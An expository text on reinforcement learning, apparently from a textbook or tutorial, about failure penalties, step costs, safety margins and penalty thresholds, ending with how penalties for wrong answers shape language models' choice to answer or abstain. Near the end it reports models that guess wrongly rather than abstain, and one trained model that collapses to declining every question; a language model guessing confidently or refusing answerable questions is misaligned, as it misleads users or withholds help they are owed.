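
A constant step cost can work very well when success is the only way to stop paying it. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards for Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to move its fingertip to a target:

- **Guiding reward:** minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it, in episodes of 1,000 steps.
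- **Contact reward:** +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, also in episodes of 1,000 steps.
- **Step cost:** −1 on every step until the fingertip is in the target and almost still, which ends the episode.

Thirty agents trained with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, on an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. The agents with a guiding reward learned fastest, while those with only a step cost learned slowest and varied most. After training, however, the step-cost agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one.

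The step-cost agents also stayed in the target longer, although their training episodes had ended on arrival. The stricter success test probably explains part of this, since only the step-cost agents had to stop to finish. On the hard version, they even beat the agents with a guiding reward when Vasan and colleagues scored both by that reward.

These tasks have no pit, and step costs keep adding up after the agent runs out of time. Each time this happens, the arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it is, and the agent incurs a reset cost. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset cost of 20, an agent that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

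This arrangement lets the designer change the time limit without changing the task. Vasan and colleagues found that the limit strongly affects learning. They counted how often an untrained agent, moving at random, reached the target in 20,000 steps. Time limits that produced more hits also led to better learning. As a rule of thumb, they looked for at least 10 hits before starting to train a real robot.

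They then trained four real robots from camera images, with five runs each:

| Robot and task | Time limit | Random hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, move camera close to a bean bag | 3 s | 12.6 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| Franka arm, same task | 6 s | 13.0 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| Franka arm, same task | 30 s | 7.8 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm, move fingertip to a red blob on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
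| Create wheeled robot, drive to a green sticky note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector small wheeled robot, find its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

All four robots learned their tasks. The hours leave out resets and battery charging. On the two arms, Vasan and colleagues also compared the step cost with a guiding reward based on how much of the target the camera could see and how well centred it was. The arms trained with a step cost were slightly faster and stayed on the target longer, but their advantage was much smaller than in simulation.

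## Why the best policy may run close to failure

A reward that is negative only inside the failure region has no term for distance from that region. Suppose one robot drives a centimetre from a ledge while another keeps a metre away. If both reach the goal on step 40, they have the same return.

When success or failure ends the episode, the expected return depends only on how likely each ending is at each step, even with a constant penalty for each step. Distance from failure therefore affects the return only if it changes the chance or timing of success or failure.

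### A corridor with five safe cells

In a simple example, an agent is in a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 5, with failure cells at 0 and 6. On each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. Entering cell 0 or 6 gives a reward of −P and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. There is no goal, and γ is below 1.

If nothing disturbs it, an agent can stay in cell 1 forever and get a return of 0, the highest possible. An agent that stays in cell 3 also gets 0, and so does one that paces between cells 1 and 5.

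If we add a wind that may push the agent one cell left or right on each move, an agent that tries to stay in cell 1 will eventually land in cell 0. An agent holding cell 2 aims every move at that cell, so it always lands in cell 1, 2 or 3 and never fails. Holding cell 3 or 4 works equally well, so the agent needs a margin of one cell but gains nothing from a second.

The agent does not always keep even this margin. If the wind pushes left on a quarter of all moves, an optimal policy that holds cell 2 still leaves the agent in cell 1, right next to failure, a quarter of the time.

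A wind that blows only from the right can only push the agent left, so the agent needs a margin on the left but not on the right. Holding cell 5 is therefore also optimal, even though it is next to the failure cell on the right.

| Wind | Cells the agent can hold without ever failing |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Up to one cell, left or right | 2, 3, 4 |
| Up to one cell, left only | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

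### Wind with no upper limit

These exact ties depend on the wind having a maximum strength. If a gust can be any size, no cell is completely safe, and each extra cell of margin makes failure slightly less likely on that side but brings the agent closer to the failure cell on the other side.

Suppose a gust hits on 10 percent of moves and blows left four times as often as right. Half of the gusts push the agent one cell, a quarter push it two, an eighth three, and so on. If the agent is still in the corridor after a gust, it walks back one cell per step.

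| Cell the agent holds | Chance of failure on the next step | Average steps until failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 12 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 24 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 39 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 40 |

The best cell is 4, not the middle one. Gusts to the right occur on only 2 percent of moves, compared with 8 percent for gusts to the left, so cell 5 is about as good as the middle even though any gust to the right from cell 5 is fatal.

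Here the agent only has to survive, so even a small reduction in risk decides where it stands. In most tasks it must also reach a goal. If gusts were a thousand times rarer, the difference in risk between cells would be tiny, and a slightly quicker route to the goal could easily outweigh it.

### The cliff walk

In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example, the quickest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner. The ten squares between those corners are the cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while stepping onto a cliff square gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

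The best route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17. The agent never slips, so the longer route has no advantage.

During training, however, the agent picks a random action 10 percent of the time so that it keeps trying alternatives (*ε-greedy exploration* with ε = 0.1). When Sutton and Barto trained two algorithms this way, Q-learning learned the route along the edge, and Sarsa learned a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid.

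Both algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards different targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ·max Q(s′, b), where the maximum is over all actions b
- **Sarsa:** r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning estimates values as if the agent will choose the best action from the next step onwards. On the edge of the cliff that means walking right, so the estimate ignores the random steps the agent will keep taking. Sarsa's target uses the agent's actual next action. When that action is a random step off the cliff, the −100 reward lowers the estimate for the square beside the cliff.

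Random steps make walking along the edge risky. With four directions to choose from, the agent takes a random step down once in 40 moves. At −100 per fall, this lowers the total reward by an average of 2.5 for every step along the edge, more than the penalty for the step itself. Over ten squares, the chance of at least one fall is about 22 percent. Walking one row higher adds two steps, but the agent then falls only if it slips down twice in a row, a chance of about 1 in 1,600.

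Q-learning therefore collected less reward than Sarsa during training, even though it had learned the optimal policy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports the same two routes when 30 percent of actions are random.

### What happens when exploration stops

Designers often turn exploration off after training. The Q-learning agent then walks along the edge without ever falling, and its return of −13 is the best possible. An agent that keeps to Sarsa's longer route gets a lower return because it takes extra steps to avoid falls that only exploration would cause.

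If exploration fades during training instead, Sarsa also moves to the edge. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Sarsa converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state while its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. If exploration continues at a fixed rate, Sarsa converges to the best policy for an agent that always explores that much, which Q-learning generally does not find. Both proofs assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

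In the cliff walk, the best route switches to the edge before exploration reaches zero. The higher route takes two extra steps, and a fall is as bad as about 105 extra steps, including the ground the agent has to cover again. The edge route is therefore better once the chance of a fall per crossing drops below about 2 percent, which happens when ε is below roughly 0.8 percent.

Singh and colleagues give a smaller example with three states and γ = 0.9. In one state, an agent that never explores can choose between an action worth 75.8 and one worth 74.9. The first action leads to a state where one of the available actions carries a large penalty, which this agent can avoid. If half of the agent's actions are random, it will sometimes take the penalized action by accident, and the first action is then worth 58.6, less than the second at 58.8.

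Q-learning leaves out falls caused by random actions during training, because the agent can stop taking those actions. It would count falls caused by a real wind that sometimes blew the agent off the cliff, since these would happen whichever action the agent chose. If the wind were strong enough to cause a fall in 22 percent of crossings, both algorithms would learn to stay away from the edge.

### States that are already lost

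So far, distance has been a fair guide to danger because the agent can stop or turn round at any moment, but a machine with momentum needs room to stop. Suppose the cart from the pole-balancing task runs without its pole on a track that extends 2.4 metres either side of the middle. If its motor can slow it by at most 2 metres per second every second, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second.

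| Distance to the end of the track | Speed towards the end | Stopping distance | Largest sudden increase in speed it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 4 m/s | 4.0 m | None, since it will crash anyway |
| 2.4 m | 3 m/s | 2.25 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 2.4 m | 0 m/s | 0 m | 3.10 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0 m/s | 0 m | 0.63 m/s |

The first cart is in the middle of the track, as far as possible from either end, but the controller cannot prevent it from failing. The last cart is parked 10 centimetres from the end and can stay there forever. It can also withstand a shove six times as hard as the second cart can, although the second cart is 24 times as far from the end.

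The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses it to work out what a failure penalty does. The cart's state is in the kernel if its stopping distance is no greater than its distance to the end. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a motion-planning textbook, derives the same rule for a point mass with limited force. Doubling the cart's speed quadruples its stopping distance.

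Under a failure-only reward, in a system without disturbances, the best return is 0 from any state inside the kernel and −P·γᵏ⁻¹ from any state outside it, where k is the latest step to which the agent can postpone failure. With P = 1, γ = 0.98 and 50 steps per second, the first cart crashes on step 37 at the latest, so its best return is about −0.48. The other three carts have a best return of 0.

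If a designer instead penalized the agent for being near the end of the track, the parked cart would score worse at that moment than the cart that is about to crash. The failure-only reward avoids this mistake, but it scores the second and third carts equally, although one can survive a shove 30 times as hard as the other can.

Massiani and colleagues computed these values for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Its state is its distance from the planet and how fast that distance is changing. When the only reward was a penalty for failure, the penalty lowered the values only of states from which failure was unavoidable. Adding a reward for reaching a stable orbit changed the values inside the kernel, but the penalty still had no effect there.

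With disturbances, the relevant set is the *invariance kernel*, the states from which the agent can avoid failure under any disturbance within the allowed limits. In the corridor with a one-cell wind, the kernel contains all five cells, including cell 1, because an agent there can step right. If gusts are unlimited, the kernel is empty. For such systems, Massiani and colleagues suggest limiting the risk of failure rather than trying to rule failure out.

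Designers can rarely measure how far a state is from the edge of the kernel. Bekris explains in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* that a robot among moving obstacles can follow a collision-free path into a state where a collision is inevitable, and that checking for such states takes a lot of computation.

An alternative to measuring distance is to count the actions that keep the agent inside the kernel. In the corridor without wind, an agent in cell 1 or 5 has two safe actions out of three, while an agent in any other cell has three. The count differs between cells 1 and 2 but not between cells 2 and 3, which matches the one-cell margin the agent needs against a one-cell wind. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, build on this idea but count the safe actions along the agent's whole future path, because a state with many safe actions may lead to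 states with very few.

### Tasks that pull the agent towards the limit

Inside the kernel, a large penalty still lets the agent go wherever the rest of the reward is highest. If that place is near the boundary, the best policy takes the agent there.

In 2025, Massiani and colleagues experimented with a pendulum that starts upright. The agent receives a penalty of 90 if the pendulum tips past 90 degrees, and at every step it loses more reward the farther the pendulum is from a target angle of 40 degrees. The motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there. The reward is graded rather than sparse, but it has no term for distance from failure.

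All the trained agents leaned the pendulum towards the target and stopped before the point where the motor could no longer hold it. None of them failed in tests without disturbances. Massiani and colleagues then added random noise to the motor's input, up to half its maximum. The agents that leaned it furthest avoided failure in only 16 percent of episodes. Agents that had trained with a larger bonus for varied actions, known as entropy regularisation, held the pendulum closer to upright, and some of them survived the same noise every time.

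A similar result applies when the designer sets an explicit limit, such as a maximum failure rate. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, the best policy within the limit is exactly at it. If that policy were below the limit, the agent could gain reward by occasionally following one of the policies that break it.

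The robot described earlier has a fast route that fails 5 percent of the time and a slow route that never fails. If the designer allows a failure rate of 2 percent and γ is 0.99, the best policy randomly picks the fast route 40 percent of the time, which makes its failure rate exactly 2 percent. The boundary in this theorem is a level of cost, so the robot may reach it while far from any physical edge.

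When the cost does measure a physical quantity, the agent may keep that quantity close to its limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trains a cart and pole to visit as wide a range of states as possible within a safety constraint. Late in training, the agent learned to push the constrained quantity to just below its threshold, because this let it accelerate harder and swing the pole up sooner.

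### Where the margins of trained agents come from

Trained agents nevertheless often stay well away from failure. Anderson's pole balancer, for example, brought the cart back towards the middle of the track, although its reward had no term for doing so. Such margins can have several causes, some of which disappear when training ends.

Real disturbances give the agent a reason to keep a margin, as in the corridor, but the agent learns a margin that suits the disturbances it trained with. An agent that learned to hold cell 2 in a one-cell wind will fail if it later meets two-cell gusts. It would have survived the first such gust at cell 3, but the training reward gave it no reason to prefer that cell.

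Exploration produces a margin in the same way, but only while the exploration lasts. Massiani and colleagues attribute Sarsa's safer route to the random actions during training. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) found an even more temporary effect with an algorithm called G-learning. In a cliff-walking task with 10 percent random actions, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than a version of Sarsa did, because early in learning it evaluates a policy that prefers paths far from the cliff.

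Approximation error can also create a margin. Most modern agents estimate values with a neural network, which tends to give similar estimates to similar states. Suppose that in the windless corridor, with P = 1, a network assigns each cell the average of its own correct value and those of its two neighbours. Cell 1 then gets (−1 + 0 + 0)/3, or about −0.33, while cells 2, 3 and 4 get 0. The agent avoids cell 1 even though that cell is safe. A more accurate network would remove this margin.

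A network's errors can also lead it to rank an action that makes failure inevitable above one that keeps the system safe. In the satellite example, with γ = 0.6 and a penalty of 1, the values of two such actions could differ by as little as 0.005 because the failure was still many steps away, so errors larger than that could reverse their order. Massiani and colleagues point out that their analysis does not hold for approximate values, because the estimates inside and outside the kernel are no longer independent.

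Sometimes a policy keeps its margin from failure only because of where the episode begins. In Cart Pole, which always starts close to balance, a policy that cancels each small deviation earns the maximum return. A policy that let the cart drift towards one end and held it there would earn the same return, so a good score in this task is weak evidence of how the agent would act if it started near the limit.

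Designers also often add rewards that favour a margin directly. The extra penalty that Lange and colleagues set near the ends of the track encouraged their agent to stay away even when it was in no danger of hitting them. This incentive remains when exploration stops or the network becomes more accurate.

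## How large the penalty for failure has to be

When an agent fails too often, the designer can raise the failure penalty P, but how far depends on the goal. The designer of a robot that works near a staircase may want it to avoid falling whenever possible. P then has to exceed some threshold, and in principle a much larger penalty works just as well. The designer of a program that answers questions may accept a few wrong answers, provided the program abstains when it is unsure. P then sets the trade-off between answering wrongly and abstaining, so it can be too high as well as too low.

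### Ruling out avoidable failures

Massiani and colleagues work out when a penalty achieves the first aim. They compare two problems that both start in the viability kernel, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. In the *constrained* problem, the agent maximises its ordinary return using only policies that never fail. In the *penalised* problem, it may use any policy but loses P when it enters the failure region. They ask which values of P give the two problems the same solutions.

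P is large enough if the highest possible return after leaving the kernel is lower than the lowest possible return from staying in it. Raising P lowers returns outside the kernel but does not change returns inside it, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty. Discounting weakens this effect, since a penalty k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. If an agent outside the kernel could delay failure for arbitrarily long, it could make any penalty negligible. Massiani and colleagues therefore assume that it can delay failure for at most T steps.

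Under this assumption, they prove that there is a finite threshold P*. For every P above it, the optimal policies of the penalised problem never fail from any state in the kernel, and no other policy that never fails has a higher return. A penalty of 1,000 times P* has the same effect inside the kernel as one just above P*. For a system that advances in steps, they give this value:

P* = [ r_out·(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

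- r_out is the highest ordinary reward per step outside the kernel. The fraction after it adds up that reward over T + 1 steps, with discounting.
- r_leave is the highest ordinary reward for an action that leaves the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest for an action that stays inside. The difference is divided by γ because the agent collects it one step before the rest.
- V_min is the return of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel. A long run of step costs makes it negative, which raises the threshold.
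- The division by γᵀ makes up for the discount on a penalty that may be T steps away.

Every term in the formula is a worst-case value, so a smaller penalty is often enough. Designers rarely know T or V_min, but they can still use the formula to see what makes a large penalty necessary.

The last term can outweigh all the others. Suppose an agent can collect 0 forever, or take an action that pays 1 immediately but makes it fail k steps later. The action is worth 1 − γᵏP, so the agent avoids it only if P is greater than 1/γᵏ:

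| Steps until failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 37,600 |
| 500 | 152 | 24,400 | 8 × 10²² |

At 50 steps per second, 100 steps last two seconds. An agent with γ = 0.9 would need a penalty 37,600 times the size of the reward to turn down a reward that leads to a crash two seconds later.

The delay matters much less if the agent benefits only after failing. If every step gives a reward of −c, inside and outside the kernel, and failure ends the episode, the agent's only reason to fail is to avoid the −c rewards of later steps. Since this benefit begins only after the failure, discounting shrinks it and the penalty by the same factor, and the threshold is cγ/(1 − γ) however long failure takes.

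### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot can drive to the far end in 5 seconds, losing 1 unit of reward per second on the way and nothing once it arrives. It can also drive off the near edge, gaining 1 unit per second during a one-second fall and then breaking. The reward is deliberately bad, since it rewards the robot for falling.

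Time is continuous in this example, and a reward t seconds away is multiplied by e^(−t/τ). A small τ makes the robot short-sighted. For a robot that starts at the near edge, their formula gives these thresholds:

| τ, in seconds | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 5.4 |
| No discounting | 6 |

The robot with the smallest τ needs by far the largest penalty because it discounts a crash one second away almost to nothing. But a robot with a very large τ needs a larger penalty than one with τ = 1.5, because it gives more weight to the negative reward accumulated over the whole drive to the far end. Without discounting, that drive has a total reward of −5 and the fall has a reward of +1 before the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 6.

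The example also shows why it helps to penalise a failure early. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first doomed state when one leads to another. If the episode ended with the penalty as soon as the robot went over the edge, the robot with τ = 0.2 would need a penalty of 0.2 instead of 59.

### Why sparse rewards need only a small penalty

With a purely sparse reward, the threshold can be zero. If the agent earns a positive reward only in a success region inside the kernel, and there is no step cost, it gains nothing by leaving the kernel, so any penalty above zero is enough. The satellite that Massiani and colleagues simulated could reach its stable orbit from everywhere in the kernel, so it would have avoided failure even without a penalty.

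Less carefully designed rewards required a large penalty. In one version, the satellite received 1 on every step at roughly the right distance from the planet, whatever its speed, so it could collect rewards while passing through on its way to a crash. The penalty had to be at least 111 to make the safe policy optimal everywhere in the kernel. In another version, the satellite lost 1 on every step at high speed and lost more for using its thruster. Some safe states then had lower values than states where failure was unavoidable, until the penalty reached 136. Both penalties are large partly because γ was 0.6, which multiplies the penalty needed by 1.67 for each extra step before failure.

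Massiani and colleagues advise choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though setting P to a billion would in theory avoid these calculations. They warn that very large penalties can cause numerical problems and discourage exploration.

### When chance can cause failure

The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Randomness can make a small penalty inadequate even with a purely sparse reward. For example, the robot choosing between a fast, risky route and a slow, safe one needed a penalty of about 4 at γ = 0.99.

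That threshold is the fast route's extra return, ignoring the penalty, divided by its extra risk. After discounting, these are 0.19 and 0.048. A smaller extra risk requires a larger penalty. If the fast route failed only 1 time in 2,000 instead of 1 time in 20, the penalty would have to be nearly 500 before the robot avoided that route.

If the agent can adjust its risk continuously, a finite penalty may never be large enough to rule out failure. For example, if driving slightly slower always makes a crash slightly less likely, the best speed balances risk against time. A larger P lowers that speed but may not remove the risk. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict ban on failure as the limiting case in which the cost of failure is infinite or the permitted risk is exactly zero.

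Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to also hold under disturbances of limited size, with the invariance kernel in place of the viability kernel. If no state is completely safe, they expect a penalty to distort the agent's behaviour.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that makes the agent minimise its probability of failure in a random environment. They consider undiscounted tasks in which the episode ends at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. Their *Minmax penalty* replaces the ordinary reward when the agent enters an unsafe state, and its size depends on two properties of the environment.

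The *diameter* D is the largest average episode length, in steps, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. A riskier policy can gain the agent at most D times the range of the ordinary rewards.

The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, Nangue Tasse and colleagues find the state where the two policies' chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Taken literally, this definition makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state, so the calculation has to leave out such pairs.

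The size of the penalty is then

(r_max − r_min)·D/C

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. If −r_min is larger than this, the penalty is −r_min. The formula divides a possible gain by a difference in risk, as in the example of the two routes.

The main example is a chain with a start, a halfway state, a goal and an unsafe state. From the start, action 1 leads to the halfway state with probability 1 − s and to the unsafe state with probability s. Action 2 swaps these probabilities. From the halfway state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − s and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A move into the unsafe state has a reward of −P, and every other move has a reward of −1.

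Without slips, the agent reaches the goal in two moves, for a return of −2. It can instead enter the unsafe state in one move, for a return of −P, so the penalty has to exceed 2. Slips make the last stage longer. An agent that gets to the halfway state pays 1 + 1/(1 − s) on average by the time it reaches the goal, and P has to exceed this amount for action 1 to be better. The Minmax penalty is larger except when s is zero:

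| Slip probability s | D | C | Minmax penalty | Penalty actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |

The 2023 paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues states that every penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the ordinary rewards are. The chain is a counterexample, since a penalty of 3 is enough at s = 0.25. One of the paper's own experiments also contradicts the claim, because a smaller penalty that left out D still produced safe policies for slip probabilities near one half.

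The claim is even more clearly false when the agent has no reason to fail. Suppose an agent stands between a pit and a goal, each one step away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and staying put gives a reward of -0.1 per step. D and C are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is 1.1. But the agent goes to the goal even if the penalty for the pit is zero, and would still do so if the pit gave a reward of 0.5.

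In a poster also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replace the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that works whatever the task's rewards are, and report that calculating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Because this penalty must also work for tasks that make failure attractive, it can be far larger than a particular task requires.

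### Learning the penalty during training

An agent usually can't measure D or C. The latest version of the work, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), uses a substitute that the agent can calculate as it learns. The agent sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state.

In the 2023 paper's procedure, the agent keeps records of the highest and lowest rewards and state values it has seen, all starting at zero. After each step, it updates these records and, if it has just entered an unsafe state, replaces the reward with the current penalty. It then learns from the step as usual, so the method works with any algorithm that estimates state values.

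The method uses the range of values in place of the range of rewards times D, and it treats C as 1. Treating C as 1 is too optimistic in a random environment, but the penalty can correct itself, because each failure lowers the estimated values of nearby states, which can widen the range and raise the penalty for the next failure.

The same feedback could also make the penalty grow without limit. If the agent visits a state from which it is certain to crash on the next step, the value of that state approaches −P. If the highest value is 1, the new penalty is P + 1, and another visit can raise it again. The growing penalty can slow learning, though it doesn't make the optimal policy less safe.

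Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in Lava Gridworld, where an agent has to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its choice 25 percent of the time. With fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. With the learned penalty, the agent had a low failure rate and learned faster than it did with the largest fixed penalties. When the researchers made the environment more random, both the learned penalty and the failure rate rose. Failures increased because the agent started next to the lava and could slip into it whatever it did.

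They then used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and made one of them harder by ending the episode at any collision. The robot received rewards for reaching a goal and for moving towards it. The researchers compared four agents over 10 runs each:

- TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a collision reward of −1
- TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a limit on the total cost of collisions and adjusts the weight of that cost during training
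- CPO, which builds the cost limit into each update of the policy
- TRPO with the learned Minmax penalty

Both constrained algorithms had a cost limit of zero. The first three agents earned high returns but kept colliding at a fairly high rate. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often and still reached its goals, but it took longer routes, which lowered its return. In a simpler task with one large obstacle, adding random actions barely changed this agent's failure rate.

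These results show that a collision reward of −1 was too small for the task, and that the constrained algorithms did not meet a cost limit of zero. The main comparison has no TRPO agent with a large penalty chosen by hand, so it is weaker evidence for learning the penalty instead of setting it manually. As Massiani and colleagues point out, an earlier Safety Gym benchmark had already shown that ordinary penalties could outperform CPO.

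The method applies only to failures that end the episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give the example of a robot for which hitting a baby should count as worse than breaking a vase.

### Choosing an acceptable risk

If some failures are acceptable, the designer needs to decide how likely success has to be before the agent makes an attempt. Suppose the agent can decline a task and receive 0. If it tries, it succeeds with probability q and earns R, or fails and loses P. Ignoring discounting, trying is worth

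qR − (1 − q)P

which is above zero when

q > P/(R + P)

With P = 9R, for example, the agent needs a 90 percent chance of success before it will attempt a task. To require a probability t, the designer sets P = R·t/(1 − t), which gives 3R for 75 percent and 99R for 99 percent. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, and a penalty of 99R makes the agent turn down tasks that it would complete 98 times out of 100.

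If declining has its own reward a, the agent should try only when its probability of success is above (P + a)/(R + P). With R = 1 and P = 9, a robot that loses 0.5 by waiting (a = −0.5) should try when that probability is above 85 percent, rather than 90 percent.

Discounting also shifts the threshold if success and failure take different amounts of time. Suppose an attempt succeeds at step 10 but fails at step 100. At γ = 0.99, the extra 90 steps cut the penalty's relative weight to 40 percent, so P = 9R requires a success probability of only about 78 percent.

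The threshold applies to each attempt and does not determine the overall failure rate. With P = 9R, an agent that meets only easy tasks may fail 1 percent of the time, while one whose tasks all have a 91 percent chance of success will fail 9 percent of the time, even though both follow the rule. A designer who wants to limit the overall failure rate has to set that limit separately.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

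A language model faces the same choice when it can either answer a question or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring encourages guessing. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, any nonzero chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

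Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. They propose that tests should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". With R = 1, this is the formula for P above, so a model that maximises its score answers only when its probability of being right is above t. They want existing tests to adopt this scoring, because a separate test for false statements has little influence if the main tests still reward guessing.

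Announcing a penalty may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points and that declining to answer would score 0. The models typically declined less than 1 percent of the time and answered more than 10 percent of questions wrongly. Raising the penalty made almost no difference, even though at a penalty of 100 they should have answered only when they were more than 99 percent sure.

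The researchers then trained models using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so λ is the failure penalty. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on difficult problems from a mathematics test called MATH. The last column below is the average score that each trained model would get if a wrong answer cost 10 points:

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Average score at a penalty of 10 |
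|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 0.35 |

Training with λ = 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and only one percentage point of correct ones. Raising λ to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers, but also about 25 points of correct ones. This is worthwhile only if wrong answers are very harmful. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the model trained with λ = 1 scores 0.81 and the one trained with λ = 10 scores 0.60.

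Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train a single model for every situation by varying the penalty λ and stating it in each prompt. The model became only slightly more cautious when the stated penalty was higher, and it did not match the models trained for one penalty.

Other researchers fix the penalty and adjust the reward for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable reward for "I don't know". If declining earns 0.5, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

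*TIAR* (2026) points out that a reward of 0 for declining, as in the earlier training method TruthRL, sets the threshold at 50 percent. TIAR instead varies the reward for declining according to how often the model's sampled answers to the question are correct. The reward is 1 if every attempted answer is wrong and falls to 0 if half are right. The threshold is still 50 percent, because at that point answering and declining are both worth 0, but the reward for declining is now much higher on a hopeless question than on a borderline one.

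Even when the reward sets the right threshold, training may not produce a policy that follows it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ between 1 and 5, it gave wrong answers less than 2 percent of the time and declined hard puzzles much more often than easy ones. With λ = 10, it declined 97 percent of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but 10 percent by step 300.

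With λ = 20, the model ended up declining every question and scored 0. The same model could have learned a much better policy, because when it was trained with λ = 10, it scored 0.56 on average even when the researchers deducted 20 points for each wrong answer.

*Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Many methods for training language models sample several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every response is "I don't know", they all score 0, and the model gets no signal that answering would have been better.

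## What training on sparse signals produces

Training can produce a policy very different from the best policy under the reward. An agent learns only from the rewards it receives, and under a sparse reward it may receive very few.

### Finding the first reward

Suppose an untrained agent picks at random between two actions and has to reach a goal n correct steps away. How long this takes depends mostly on what a wrong action does. In a corridor, a wrong action moves the agent back one cell, or leaves it in place at the starting wall, and the agent needs n(n + 1) steps on average. In a task that works like a combination lock, a wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and it needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average.

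| Correct steps needed | Average steps, corridor | Average steps, lock | Time for the lock at 50 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 62 | 1.2 seconds |
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 | 41 seconds |
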